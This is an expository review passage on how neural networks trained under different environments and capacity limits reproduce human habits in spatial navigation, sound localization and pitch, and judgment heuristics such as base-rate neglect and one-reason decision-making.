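In the third experiment, participants who chose their own landmarks reached the goal in fewer steps than those who had to study randomly chosen ones. They tended to pick squares near the centre and to spread them out so that one was never far away. A network also did better with the self-chosen landmarks, so the benefit did not come only from people remembering their own choices better.

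### Why many people keep to the known route

Liu and Borisyuk's agents came to use an open shortcut almost every time once they had enough exposure to it. Many people in the dual-solution paradigm keep to the route they were taught, even when a shorter path is open. Part of this difference comes from the amount of practice. Each agent trained for six million steps, in attempts of at most 200 steps, so even with p = 0.1 it would have encountered the open shortcut at least about 3,000 times.

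People can adapt quickly when they expect the layout to change. De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) rearranged the barriers in a maze every ten trials (*Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*). Both people and rats reached the goal on the first trial in many of the new layouts.

#### Knowledge

Some people may follow the route because they don't know the layout well enough to leave it. In *The role of distal landmarks and individual differences in acquiring spatial representations*, Buckley, Austen and McGregor (2024) taught participants a route through a virtual garden maze, then asked them to point to objects hidden behind the maze's walls and to find their way between those objects. People who pointed more accurately were better at taking shortcuts but no better at following the route. People did worse at both pointing and taking shortcuts when the route had more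 turns. Buckley and colleagues also made every available shortcut save the same distance, which earlier studies had not done.

But a shortcut doesn't always require survey knowledge. In *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, Muryy and Glennerster (2021) put people in virtual mazes with hidden "wormholes" that made the layout physically impossible, so no consistent map of it could exist. People made large errors when pointing in these mazes, but they could usually still find the shortest route between objects they remembered. Knowing which junctions had led to which objects may have been enough.

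Someone who follows a learned route may still have survey knowledge. In *Modifying Spatial Navigation Strategy through Task Instruction in Younger and Older Adults* (2023), young women switched strategy when told to take the shortest route, so they evidently knew more about the layout than their earlier choices had suggested. Older adults did not switch, perhaps because they lacked this knowledge.

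#### Habit

Brain scans taken while people learn the maze fit an explanation based on habit. Hegarty and colleagues report that people who later take more shortcuts show more activity in the hippocampus, which is involved in spatial memory. Those who later follow the learned route show more in the caudate nucleus, which is involved in forming habits. People threatened with an electric shock kept to learned routes more often in one experiment, and time pressure had a similar effect in another. A third study found no effect from two other kinds of stress.

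A person can also have both a habit and a mental map. Some of the 27 people in the maze task mentioned earlier followed their usual route whenever they started on it, but took the shortest path when they started elsewhere. They may have had a map and used it only when they had no habit to follow.

#### The cost of planning

Working out a new path takes effort, and it may not save enough time to be worth it. In *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues (2023) measure this effort in bits. They treat the learned route as a default plan that takes no effort to follow, and any other plan takes more effort the further it departs from the default. For example, if someone's default at a crossroads is to pick one of four directions at random, a firm plan to go north takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits of effort. If their default is always to go north, the same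 plan takes no effort.

Suppose a shortcut saves six steps but requires four bits of planning. Someone who would walk one extra step to avoid each bit of planning should take the shortcut, because they would walk only four extra steps to avoid planning it. Someone who would walk two extra steps per bit should stay on the longer route, because they would walk up to eight. Both make the best choice given how they weigh planning against walking, although only the first takes the shortest path.

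Lancia and colleagues applied this measure to an earlier experiment with a maze of 12 landmarks. One group had been told to go to the goal, and the other to take a shortcut. The first group put more effort into planning when a shortcut would save more. The second group found shorter paths, but less often got the best possible result for the effort they put in. Most people's effort also varied a lot from trial to trial, so sorting them into fixed types would be misleading.

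On this account, keeping to the known route can be a sensible heuristic. It ignores whatever the person knows about the layout, but in this maze it always leads to the goal eventually, because the route passes every landmark. Liu and Borisyuk's agents have no comparable reason to keep to the longer route. Their network does the same amount of computation at every step, whichever path they take, and only the delay lowers their reward. Lowering the agents' reward each time they leave a practised route would test whether a penalty for the effort of planning is enough to make them as reluctant as people to leave it.

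## Environment and the limits of the ear: experiments on hearing

Liu and Borisyuk's agents perceived their maze in a way quite unlike human vision. Hearing allows a closer comparison with people. Physiologists know in some detail which signals the ear sends to the brain, so researchers can simulate them, and psychologists have spent decades recording how people respond to carefully altered sounds. Researchers can train a network on these simulated signals, see which human-like responses it acquires, and then retrain it with a different simulated ear or different sounds to see which of those responses disappear.

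These habits concern which cues a listener relies on. Some are heuristics, and others involve cues that become shortcut features when the listener moves somewhere with different sounds.

### Building a listener

Francl and McDermott (2020), in *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted*, trained networks to locate sounds. They placed each of 385 natural sounds, such as animal calls, chopping and thunder, at many positions in five simulated rooms. The walls reflected the sound, and background noise came from several other directions.

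The simulation then passed this mixture through a pair of virtual ears. Recordings made with a standard mannequin supplied the effects of the head, torso and outer ears. A model of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates frequencies, split the sound at each ear into 36 frequency bands. The network had to use one second of this signal to choose among 504 directions, which differed in horizontal angle (azimuth) and vertical angle (elevation).

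Francl and McDermott briefly trained 1,500 network designs, kept the ten most accurate and trained those further. The average error in locating new sounds was 4.4 degrees in azimuth and 5.3 in elevation, not counting confusions between front and back. On recordings from a mannequin in a real conference room, the networks were about as accurate as people had been in an earlier experiment, though the people had listened without noise or echoes. Networks trained with two bare microphones instead of ears on a head did worse.

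The training data contained no human responses. Francl and McDermott then gave the networks classic listening tests with clicks, tones and bursts of noise, none of which had appeared in training.

### Time, loudness and the shape of the ear

A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear earlier and is louder there. How useful each difference is depends on the sound's frequency. A typical delay between the ears is 400 microseconds. A 500 Hz tone repeats every 2,000 microseconds, so the delay is a fifth of a cycle and easy to interpret. A 4,000 Hz tone repeats every 250 microseconds, so the delay is longer than a cycle and a listener can't tell which peak at one ear matches which peak at the other. Loudness differences are more useful at high frequencies, because the head blocks high frequencies much better than low ones.

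To measure how much listeners rely on each cue, experimenters add a delay or loudness difference between the ears and ask where the sound seems to come from. If they add 200 microseconds of delay and the sound seems to move to a place where the natural delay would be 150 microseconds greater, the time cue has a weight of 150/200, or 0.75. People give time differences a large weight at low frequencies and a small one at high frequencies, and the reverse for loudness differences. The networks did the same. Loudness differences also had a modest effect on both people and networks at low frequencies, which is an exception to the textbook rule. Neglecting the delay in a high-pitched sound is a shortcut that discards little information a listener could have used.

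Neither difference gives much information about elevation. To judge it, people use the folds of the outer ear, which strengthen some frequencies and weaken others depending on where the sound comes from. Francl and McDermott tested the trained networks with the ears of 45 other people. The networks could generally no longer judge elevation, but their judgments of azimuth hardly changed. People are affected in the same way when experimenters put moulds in their ears.

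Another test uses two clicks, one from a loudspeaker on each side, separated by a very short delay. People hear a single click at the position of the first. This is called the precedence effect, and the networks showed it too. At longer delays people hear two clicks, but the networks could report only one position and gave one in between. The precedence effect is a heuristic because it largely ignores where the later sound came from. It works well indoors, where an echo travels further than the direct sound and so arrives later, from a misleading direction.

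### Worlds without echoes or noise

Francl and McDermott then trained the ten networks again in three altered environments. One had no echoes, one had no background noise, and the third had bursts of noise in a narrow band of frequencies instead of natural sounds. Each change made the networks behave less like people across the whole set of tests.

Training without echoes eliminated the precedence effect, which the other two changes left largely intact. Of the three changes, training without noise most disrupted the improvement in accuracy when a sound contains a wider range of frequencies. In the test with other people's ears, the networks trained on narrow bursts differed most from human listeners, probably because they had never learned the outer ear's cues to elevation, which are spread over many frequencies.

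All three groups were also worse at locating sounds in the real conference room. For the networks trained without echoes, using the later part of a sound was harmless during training, but in a real room it probably became a shortcut feature. Psychologists had long suspected that the precedence effect is an adaptation to echoes, and the retrained networks make this much more plausible, provided human hearing has adapted to a similar task.

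### Pitch: the ear or the sounds?

The pitch of a voice or violin depends on its fundamental frequency. A note with a fundamental of 200 Hz also contains frequencies of 400 Hz, 600 Hz, 800 Hz and so on. These are its harmonics, numbered upward from the fundamental, which is number 1. People can hear small differences in pitch if a note contains low-numbered harmonics, but they do much worse if it has only high-numbered ones. The usual explanation is that the cochlea separates the low harmonics and blurs the high ones together.

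Saddler and colleagues tested this by training 400 networks to identify the fundamental frequency of speech and instrument sounds in noise, using clips lasting a twentieth of a second. The median error was well below 1 percent, similar to that of skilled human listeners. Like people, the ten most accurate networks did better with low-numbered harmonics than with high-numbered ones. In four of five classic experiments, networks that were more accurate on natural sounds produced results more like people's. The match was imperfect. For example, the networks' performance began to deteriorate at a somewhat lower harmonic than people's did.

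Changing how finely the cochlea separates frequencies had surprisingly little effect on the networks' pitch discrimination. The smallest pitch difference they could detect was 0.32 percent with normal filters and 0.27 percent with filters half as wide. Discrimination became poor at around the sixth harmonic with both, as it did with filters twice as wide and with an artificial cochlea that separated all harmonics equally well.

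Speech and music have most of their energy at low frequencies. When Saddler and colleagues trained networks on synthetic tones with the opposite balance, the networks became good with high-numbered harmonics and poor with low-numbered ones, the reverse of the human pattern. Their results had a correlation of −0.98 with people's. So the ear does not make people's weakness with high-numbered harmonics inevitable. A learner that mostly hears speech and music has more reason to become good with the low-numbered ones.

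The ear still matters through phase locking, the tendency of nerve fibres from the cochlea to fire in step with the sound wave. In the standard simulation, phase locking starts to weaken at about 3,000 Hz. Lowering that limit to 1,000 Hz or less made the networks worse at pitch and less like people, while raising it to 9,000 Hz had little effect. Saddler and colleagues also removed the simulated ear and let networks learn their own filters from the raw sound wave. Unlike people, these networks could extract little pitch information from high-numbered harmonics. Fully end-to-end learning therefore gave a poorer model of human hearing than learning behind a fixed simulated ear.

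#### The missing fundamental

If an experimenter removes the 200 Hz component from a 200 Hz note, people still hear the same pitch, because the remaining harmonics fit a fundamental of 200 Hz. Networks trained in loud background noise could also determine pitch when the fundamental was missing. They detected pitch differences of less than 1 percent even when the lowest harmonic present was the fifth.

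In networks trained without noise, performance dropped sharply once the first two harmonics were missing. These networks seem to have relied mostly on the lowest harmonic. That shortcut works when there is no background noise, but it can fail in traffic, where noise may cover that harmonic. People may therefore be able to hear a missing fundamental because they have to hear voices and music over other sounds.

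### How precise does the nerve have to be?

Researchers have argued for decades about whether the brain uses all the timing information in the auditory nerve. To study this question, Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks reveal the task-dependent necessity*, trained networks on three everyday tasks. Each simulated ear had 32,000 nerve fibres, with phase locking limited to 3,000, 1,000, 320 or 50 Hz. With the 50 Hz limit, the nerve still carries the strength of each frequency but almost none of the fine timing.

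| Task | Cost of lowering the limit from 3,000 to 50 Hz | Limit that gave the most human-like behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Locating sounds | average error 6.4 degrees larger | 1,000 Hz |
| Recognizing voices | accuracy 10.5 percentage points lower | 320 Hz or higher, with little difference above that |
| Recognizing words | accuracy 2.1 percentage points lower | 320 Hz or higher, with little difference above that |

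In all three tasks, performance stopped improving much at about the limit where the networks came to resemble people. This suggests that human hearing uses precise timing only about as far as it helps with a task.

Networks with poor timing got worse at locating sounds and also switched to other cues. They relied more than people do on loudness at low frequencies and on the effects of the outer ear for azimuth. But the precedence effect survived even at 50 Hz. Together with Francl and McDermott's results, this suggests that echoes in the training environment cause the effect, rather than precise timing in the nerve.

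#### Recognizing a voice by its pitch

People find a familiar voice harder to recognize when software has raised or lowered its pitch. Saddler and McDermott confirmed this with recordings of celebrities, and tested the networks on pitch-shifted versions of voices they had been trained on. Networks with a limit of 320 Hz or higher also did worse with shifted voices. The 50 Hz networks were less affected by the shifts than people were.

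People and networks both recognize voices less well when the pitch changes, but networks do so only if their simulated ear represents timing precisely enough. The probable reason is that precise timing makes pitch available as a cue. Pitch helps to identify a speaker in noise, but a learner that relies on it does worse when it changes. Whether pitch counts as a shortcut depends on whether a listener is supposed to recognize a friend whose voice has gone up by an octave.

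Word recognition reveals less about the ear. People recognized between 25 and 80 percent of words, depending on which of 43 kinds of background noise they heard. At every level of timing precision, the networks' scores accounted for about 95 percent of the variation that any model could explain, so the match doesn't show how much precision people need. A more specialized test separated the networks. People understand speech in noise better when the speech keeps the fine detail of its sound wave, and networks with timing precision limited to 50 Hz lost this benefit.

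#### Better than human

With the standard limit of 3,000 Hz, networks could detect timing differences of about 20 microseconds between the ears for tones of up to 2,500 Hz. People's ability to do this declines rapidly above 1,000 Hz and is gone by about 1,500 Hz. In the brain, signals from each ear pass through several connections before they meet and lose some precision on the way, whereas the networks could compare the signals from the two ears immediately.

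Saddler and McDermott therefore made the networks process each ear separately at first, losing some timing information. The superhuman sensitivity disappeared, but the networks located natural sounds in noise about as well as before, so comparing the two ears' signals earlier would apparently help people little in everyday listening. The researchers added this limit after finding the mismatch, although they had an independent reason for it from anatomy. They acknowledge that the human auditory nerve may instead be less precise than the standard simulation assumes.

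Researchers can use the same method to study impaired hearing. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* describes networks that learned to recognize words and locate sounds from the simulated signals of an implant instead of a healthy ear.

### Betting on where a sound is

Listeners can also judge how reliable their own answers are. The beeping of a reversing truck is hard to locate because its energy is concentrated at a few frequencies, while footsteps are much easier to locate. In *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments*, Govindarajan, Alavilli and McDermott (2025) asked whether people's confidence reflects such differences in difficulty.

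Their network does not name a single direction. It gives a probability distribution over directions, which can be narrow or broad, or have one peak in front of the listener and another behind. The principle is easiest to see with a single bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the true value is y, the loss is

L = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Suppose the estimate μ is wrong by 10 degrees. With σ = 2, which is far too confident, the loss is 14.1. With σ = 50 it is 4.9, and with σ = 10 it is 3.7, the lowest possible for that error. Over many sounds, the network lowers its loss by making σ match the size of its typical errors, so it can learn how uncertain to be without uncertainty labels.

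In the first betting experiment, people heard tones and bursts of noise from an array of loudspeakers. They marked each sound's position on a tablet and bet between 1 and 5 cents on their answer. They bet more on noise with a wide range of frequencies than on pure tones, and more on sounds straight ahead than on those to the side. The network's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with people's bets across conditions. In a second experiment, where people judged whether a sound came from in front or behind, the correlation was 0.95.

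Govindarajan and colleagues then used the network to rate 160 natural sounds and chose ten that were easy for it to locate and ten that were hard. People located the easy sounds more accurately and bet more on those answers. A standard network, trained to pick one of 504 directions, matched people's bets less well over the three experiments (0.81, against 0.90 for the new network). Its training rewards putting all the probability on the labelled direction, which encourages overconfidence.

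These correlations show that people's confidence and the network's rise and fall in the same conditions, but not that people accurately judge how often they are wrong. The researchers converted the network's confidence to the five-point betting scale by ranking its trials, which removes any general over- or underconfidence. People might also have used a heuristic, such as betting little on any beep. The experiment with natural sounds makes such a simple rule less likely, but a better one could still produce similar bets.

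In a further test, several neighbouring loudspeakers played noise together. People judged the sound to be wide, yet they bet more on its location than on that of a pure tone, which seemed narrow. The network represents location with a single distribution, so it can't distinguish a wide sound from one whose location is uncertain.

### Infants do not get exact labels

All these networks learned from exact answers. Francl and McDermott's needed more than a million labelled examples, but nobody tells a baby the exact direction of each sound. If such labels were essential, the networks would be a poor guide to how people could acquire the same habits.

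Chu, Luk and Goodman (2025), in *Learning spatial hearing via innate mechanisms*, found that much cruder feedback can be enough. Newborns turn their heads towards sounds and are fairly good at telling left from right. The researchers built this ability into a simulated listener as a fixed "teacher", modelled on brainstem cells that compare the loudness at the two ears. It signals only left or right and is sometimes wrong. A separate network, the "student", has to learn the exact direction.

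Suppose a sound is 50 degrees to the right and the student's estimate is 40. The simulated listener turns 40 degrees, and the sound is now 10 degrees to its right. The teacher signals "right", so the training procedure raises the student's estimate for sounds like this one. The signal doesn't include the size of the error, but training doesn't need it if the loss is the absolute error, |y* − y|, where y* is the true angle and y the estimate. The slope of this loss is equally steep for large and small errors and varies only in sign, which the teacher's signal provides.

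The method corrects confusions between front and back even though the teacher can't distinguish the two. If a sound is 170 degrees to the right, almost directly behind, and the student estimates 10 degrees, the listener turns by 10 degrees and finds the sound still on its right, so the estimate increases toward the correct angle.

After training, the student's average error was 2.7 degrees around the full circle. Random mistakes by the teacher mostly slowed learning, although four of 96 runs with various teachers failed because the feedback was too noisy. A consistent mistake was more harmful. If the teacher's "straight ahead" was off by 5 degrees, the student's map shifted by about the same amount.

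The teacher also helped after simulated hearing loss. When the loss was equal in both ears, the student's estimates became unreliable, but the teacher could still distinguish left from right and retrain the student. Loss in one ear biased the teacher itself, but two sounds labelled "left" or "right" were enough to correct it. In a harder version, where the listener could turn its head by only 30 degrees and the teacher used one ear, the student still learned azimuth and elevation with an average error of 3.1 degrees.

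Evidence from people also suggests that they can learn to locate sounds without precise instruction. Chu and colleagues note that people born blind can locate sounds as well as sighted people, and sometimes better. *But What Behavior?* (Froemke, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which four adults wore ear moulds for six weeks. At first they could hardly judge the elevation of sounds, but they recovered over several weeks without any training. When they took the moulds out, they could immediately judge elevation with their unaltered ears. Francl and McDermott's networks reproduced only the initial loss, because their weights no longer changed after training.

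Chu and colleagues have not shown that this kind of learning leads to all the human habits. Their network received only loudness, so it could not learn to balance loudness and timing as people do. It also located sounds from the side much more accurately than people do. It needed roughly 100,000 sounds to reduce its error to 10 degrees, though the researchers were not trying to model how fast people learn. In Francl's doctoral thesis, *Modeling and Evaluating Human Sound Localization in the Natural Environment* (2022), a network learned instead from how sounds change as the head moves. It too learned to represent location without being given the true directions.

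### Listening outside the laboratory

Froemke warns that a laboratory test captures only one or a few aspects of a complex behaviour. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, and those without receptors for the hormone oxytocin seemed to do so normally when researchers tested them after five days together. But when researchers tested them after six hours, the voles showed no preference for their partners.

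The listening experiments are open to a similar objection. In most of them, a stationary listener hears one stationary sound. Outside the laboratory, people turn their heads to tell whether a sound is in front or behind, and they follow one voice among several. A network that agrees with people about two clicks might not agree with them in a crowded room. The objection is a bigger problem for claims that a network hears like a person than for the experiments with altered worlds. Those experiments compare networks that differ only in their training, so the loss of the precedence effect needs explaining whatever other tests find.

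Froemke also doubts that humans have any one natural habitat. Francl and McDermott represented the natural environment with five simulated rooms, in which sounds were equally likely to come from any direction. Removing the echoes showed that echoes matter, but could not show whether caves, forests or apartments shaped human hearing most.

Tests with more varied sounds have had mixed results. Francl and McDermott's networks located some instruments to within about a degree and others only to within 40 degrees. The pandemic prevented a proper experiment with people, so Francl sat blindfolded in a rotating chair, tried to point at the loudspeaker, and had difficulty with the same sounds as the networks. Saddler and McDermott later played 460 natural sounds to 11 people surrounded by loudspeakers. Their networks with precise timing were nearly as accurate as people in moderate noise. People did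 better in the loudest noise, perhaps because the networks sometimes located the noise instead of the sound.

Francl's thesis includes a larger test of this kind, with natural sounds in a realistic setting. The network predicted well above chance which sounds people would find hard to locate. But its errors were biased in different directions from people's, which average accuracy alone would not have shown.

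## Rules of thumb in judgment: what networks learn when capacity is short

In the hearing experiments, the habits that networks shared with people came mainly from the sounds they trained on and the signals from a simulated ear. The researchers did not restrict the size of the networks. But psychologists have long suspected that people rely on heuristics partly because their memory and attention are limited. Researchers have tested this idea by restricting how much networks can store or compute and training them on judgment problems without showing them any human answers.

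### Neglecting the base rate

Suppose that out of every 100 parcels from a warehouse, 20 contain something broken and 80 are intact. Twelve of the broken parcels and 16 of the intact ones have dented boxes, so a dent is three times as likely when the contents are broken (60 percent against 20 percent). A customer who receives a dented box should therefore put the probability that the contents are broken at 12 in 28, or about 0.43. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since multiplying prior odds of 1 to 4 by a likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7.

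A customer who thinks only about the dent, and not about how rare broken parcels are, gets odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, define it as giving too little weight to prior information, so the term also covers people who use the base rate but not enough. In other experiments people make the opposite mistake, called conservatism, and give too little weight to the new evidence. One formula can describe both:

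new odds = (prior odds)ᵃ × (likelihood ratio)ᵇ

In Bayes' rule, a and b both equal 1. For the dented parcel, lowering a alone to 0.5 raises the estimate from 0.43 to 0.60, and lowering b alone to 0.5 reduces it from 0.43 to 0.30.

Ashinoff and colleagues point out that base-rate neglect should also make people's beliefs depend on the order in which they receive evidence. Suppose someone starts undecided, then gets one clue that triples the odds and another that divides them by three. By Bayes' rule the clues cancel out. But if each belief serves as the prior for the next, and the prior gets only half its proper weight (a = 0.5), the person ends up at a probability of 0.63 when the favourable clue comes last and 0.37 when it comes first.

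Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Learning to Infer*, trained networks with a limited number of hidden units to answer many probability questions. According to the review of meta-learning by Binz and colleagues, a network with one hidden unit reproduced many human biases, including both base-rate neglect and conservatism.

Such a small network has to represent everything it knows about a question with a single number, so it can't weigh the prior and the evidence well in every case. It learns to neglect whichever source of information was seldom useful in training. For example, a network might train only on warehouses where between 45 and 55 percent of the parcels were broken. For a dent with a likelihood ratio of 3, the correct answers all lie between 0.71 and 0.79. Answering 0.75 every time is off by at most 0.04, so the network can use its one unit for the evidence. At a warehouse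 where only a fifth of the parcels are broken, the same answer would be far too high. A network that trained on weak evidence and very unequal base rates would tend to be conservative instead.

On this account, the shortage of units forces the network to drop something, and the training environment determines what. This could explain why psychologists have found both biases in people, if the experiments resembled different parts of everyday life.

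### One good reason, or all of them equally

Many judgments involve more than two pieces of information. Suppose a student is choosing between two summer jobs. The first pays better, while the second is closer to home and has better hours. If we score each difference as 1 when it favours the first job and −1 when it favours the second, the scores for pay, distance and hours are (1, −1, −1). Pay matters most to the student, with a weight of 0.6, followed by distance (0.4) and hours (0.3).

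| Rule | Calculation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weight every cue by its importance | 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1 | second job |
| Weight all cues equally | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | second job |
| Use only the most important cue | 1 | first job |

The last two rules are heuristics. One-reason decision-making uses only one cue, while equal weighting uses every cue but gives them all the same weight. Neither is always worse than full weighting. If the weight of pay were 0.8, it would outweigh the other two cues together, and the one-reason rule would give the same answer as full weighting. Equal weighting loses little when the cues are about equally important.

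Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) asked where these two heuristics come from in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*. They used meta-learning to train recurrent networks on choices of this kind. In each choice, a network sees two options with several numerical cues, predicts which is better, and then receives the correct answer. From a few such choices, it has to learn how much each cue matters in the current task.

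The network outputs a weight for each cue, and a fixed formula turns the weighted sum into a probability of choosing each option. Researchers can therefore read the network's strategy from its weights. It is using equal weighting if all four weights are the same, and the one-reason rule if only one weight is nonzero. It can also produce any other combination of weights.

#### A price on every bit

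A procedure can be cheap to store and expensive to run, or the other way round. A recipe for stock fits on a small card but takes all day to cook. Removing hidden units, as Dasgupta and colleagues did, reduces the memory a network needs while it is running. Binz and colleagues instead limited how much information it takes to write the network down. They trained it to minimize

L = prediction loss + β × description length

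The prediction loss is the sum of −log p over all the choices in a task, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct option. The description length is the number of bits needed to specify the network's connection weights. The researchers measured it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. They compared the distribution of the trained weights with a default that favours zeros, so a network with few connections has a short description.

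The number β sets how much each bit needed to describe a network adds to its total loss. Suppose that one network has a prediction loss of 5.0 and takes 300 bits to describe, while another has a loss of 5.6 and takes 100 bits. When β is 0.001, the larger network has the lower total (5.3 against 5.7), but when β is 0.01, the smaller one does (6.6 against 8.0). When β is zero, training produces something close to the best possible statistical strategy.

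Each training task had four cues and ten choices. In one environment, the cues always appeared in order of importance, but the network had to learn whether high values were good or bad. In another, high values were always good, but the order of importance was unknown. A third environment provided neither piece of information.

To compare strategies, Binz and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For d cues with weights w, ignoring their signs, it is

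G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d Σᵢ wᵢ)

It is 0 when all the weights are equal. With four cues, it reaches its maximum of 0.75 when one cue has all the weight. The student's three weights for the summer jobs give 0.15.

With a penalty of 0.01 per bit, networks given the cues' order of importance almost always had a coefficient near the maximum, which means they had learned the one-reason rule. Networks given the direction of the cues had coefficients near 0, which means they weighted the cues equally. Networks given neither learned to combine cues with different weights, and their coefficients varied widely.

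These results make sense given what each network still has to learn. When the most important cue is already known, a network can do fairly well by learning only whether high values of that cue are good. If high values are known to be always good, it can add up the values even before receiving any feedback.

Learning about the environment was not enough to make the networks keep to the heuristics, though. Without a penalty on the bits they stored, networks leaned towards the same rules at the start of a task but moved towards weighting several cues as feedback came in. Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument about variance can explain why a simple rule is a good choice while data are scarce, but the networks kept to the rule for the whole task only when storage was penalised.

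### Students and alien athletes

Binz and colleagues then tested whether people use the same rules under the same conditions. Psychology students in Marburg saw four numbers for each of two aliens, predicted which alien would win at a sport, and then learned the result. They played 30 rounds of ten choices each, and the importance of the numbers changed from round to round. The researchers told one group that the numbers were in order of importance, and another that higher numbers were always better.

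| What the students knew | Prediction of the bounded network | Best description of the students' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Order of importance | one reason | one reason for 23 of 28 |
| Direction | equal weighting | equal weighting for all 24 |
| Neither (two cues only) | weighted combination | bounded network for 22 of 27 |

This strongly supports the predictions in the first two conditions, especially because earlier evidence for one-reason decisions came mostly from experiments in which looking up information took time, money or effort. When information was freely available, people usually seemed to combine several cues. Here the students could freely see all the numbers, and most of those who knew the order still relied on one.

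The evidence from the third condition is weaker. The researchers first ran it with four cues, as in the other experiments, but the 23 participants chose correctly only 57 percent of the time, and nine did not do reliably better than chance. The bounded network best described only nine of the 23. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with two cues, which made the task manageable but reduced the effort a heuristic could save.

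The bounded network also described each group as a whole better than either heuristic did. In the first group, some students used more than one cue, and a network with a smaller penalty per bit could imitate them. In the second group, most of the network's advantage came from the first choice of each round. The students knew that high numbers were good and did well immediately. The bounded network had learned this in training, but the version of equal weighting in the comparison had to learn it from feedback in every round. The "ideal" statistical model also lacked this information. Some of the bounded network's advantage therefore came from this prior information rather than from its limited capacity.

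### Training tasks from a language model

Binz and colleagues generated their training tasks from simple probability distributions and acknowledged that real decisions may differ. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) used the language model Claude 2 to generate theirs, reasoning that a model trained on an enormous amount of text might have learned what everyday problems are like. Claude 2 first generated realistic quantities, such as the sodium, fat and protein in a food as cues to whether it is healthy, and then numerical examples. The researchers trained networks by meta-learning on thousands of these tasks and called the result Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference (ERMI).

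ERMI has no penalty for using more bits. In the alien task, the average Gini coefficient of its weights was 0.34 when the network had trained on cues in order of importance, 0.07 when high values were good, and 0.18 without either kind of help. People show the same ordering. But 0.34 is less than half of the maximum for four cues. Weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1 would give about the same value, and someone with those weights still uses all four cues. Jagadish and colleagues describe this as a one-reason strategy, but ERMI's preference for one cue is much weaker than the bounded network's.

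ERMI was compared with the two heuristics, a standard network and a meta-learned network trained on hand-specified tasks. It best explained the choices of an estimated 73 percent of people in the experiment with two cues and 63 percent in the one with four. However, both experiments come from the condition without hints, where Binz and colleagues had not expected a heuristic, and the comparison left out the bounded network. It therefore doesn't show whether realistic tasks make a capacity limit unnecessary.

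The language model's tasks helped most clearly with learning how one quantity depends on another. People tend to expect a straight, rising line that passes near zero, and about 75 percent of the language model's examples were straight lines, mostly rising and starting near zero. Like people, ERMI learned rising lines more easily than falling ones. In one experiment, people saw scatter plots and drew the curve they thought lay behind the points. ERMI predicted their curves with an average squared error of 0.017 within the range of the points and 0.022 beyond it, compared with 0.026 and 0.042 for a network trained on hand-specified functions. The expectation of a rising line works as a rule of thumb here, and the training environment seems to explain it without assuming a shortage of capacity.

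ERMI also came first in two experiments on sorting objects into categories, but by smaller margins. In one, it best explained an estimated 43 percent of people, against 41 percent for an older statistical model. In the other, it best explained an estimated 32 percent, against 24 percent for a model that compares new objects with remembered ones. Jagadish and colleagues say that ERMI largely leaves out cognitive limits and that adding them might explain more of people's behaviour. *Bounded Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference Explains Human Category Learning*, by Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues, applies a bounded version of the approach to categories.

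### Starting from people's limits

A penalty per bit is convenient for training networks, but nobody has measured such a penalty in people. Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, instead looked for limits in people before building any into a network.

Participants in the experiment had to work out where an invisible ball left an H-shaped maze. The ball entered at the crossbar and went left or right, then up or down. Three clicks marked when it entered, when it turned at the end of the crossbar, and when it exited. Participants could see the lengths of the arms and had seen how fast the ball moved, so they could infer its probable path from the two intervals between the clicks.

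Suppose the ball takes 0.5 seconds to cross the left half of the crossbar and 0.75 seconds to cross the right half. Someone who judges the first interval to be 0.58 seconds will lean towards the left. But then the second interval is 0.88 seconds. Each arm on the left takes only 0.63 seconds, while one on the right takes 0.88, so the ball probably went right.

The best strategy compares all four routes using both intervals. A simpler strategy, which Ramadan and colleagues call hierarchical, chooses left or right from the first interval alone and then considers only the two arms on that side. This is a heuristic because it ignores the second interval's evidence about the first turn. The 47 participants fell between these two strategies. Their answers best fit a model that chooses a side first but reconsiders if neither arm on that side fits. In a small laboratory group, participants' eyes often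 moved to one side early and sometimes switched to the other side at the end, mostly when the first decision had been difficult.

Three further experiments looked for the reasons:

- When participants had to follow four invisible balls at once, they did much worse than their sense of timing would have allowed. This suggests that people can't evaluate all four routes in parallel.
- When participants saw the maze only after hearing the clicks, their judgments became less precise. Reconsidering a route from memory therefore has a cost.
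- When participants saw half of the maze and could ask for the other half afterwards, those with more precise memories asked for it more often on trials where the ball had gone there. The relationship was modest, accounting for about 18 percent of the variation between people.

Ramadan and colleagues then trained recurrent networks on the maze, all with timing errors similar to people's. Networks with no further limits used the best strategy, while those that could attend to only one side at a time used the hierarchical strategy. The researchers next trained the networks to choose the exit that best fitted their own noisy measurements instead of the correct one. These networks learned to switch sides when necessary, and their answers again resembled the best strategy. The networks resembled people only when each reconsideration also added noise to the remembered intervals.

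With very little noise, the networks reconsidered freely and behaved almost optimally, but with a lot of noise they rarely reconsidered their first choice of side.

The bottleneck practically forced the networks to use the hierarchical strategy, so they did not discover it by themselves. They did learn when reconsidering was worthwhile, and that part of the result best supports an explanation based on limited capacity. The separate experiments also make it harder to object that the researchers picked the limits to fit the answers.

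### Limits fitted to the answers

That objection does apply to Binz and colleagues' experiments with alien athletes. They fitted the penalty per bit to each student's choices, picking from seven values. The model can describe someone who uses several cues with a low penalty, or someone who uses one cue with a high penalty, so its good fit to individuals is less impressive than it looks. The prediction about which heuristic people would use is more convincing because it came from simulations with a fixed penalty.

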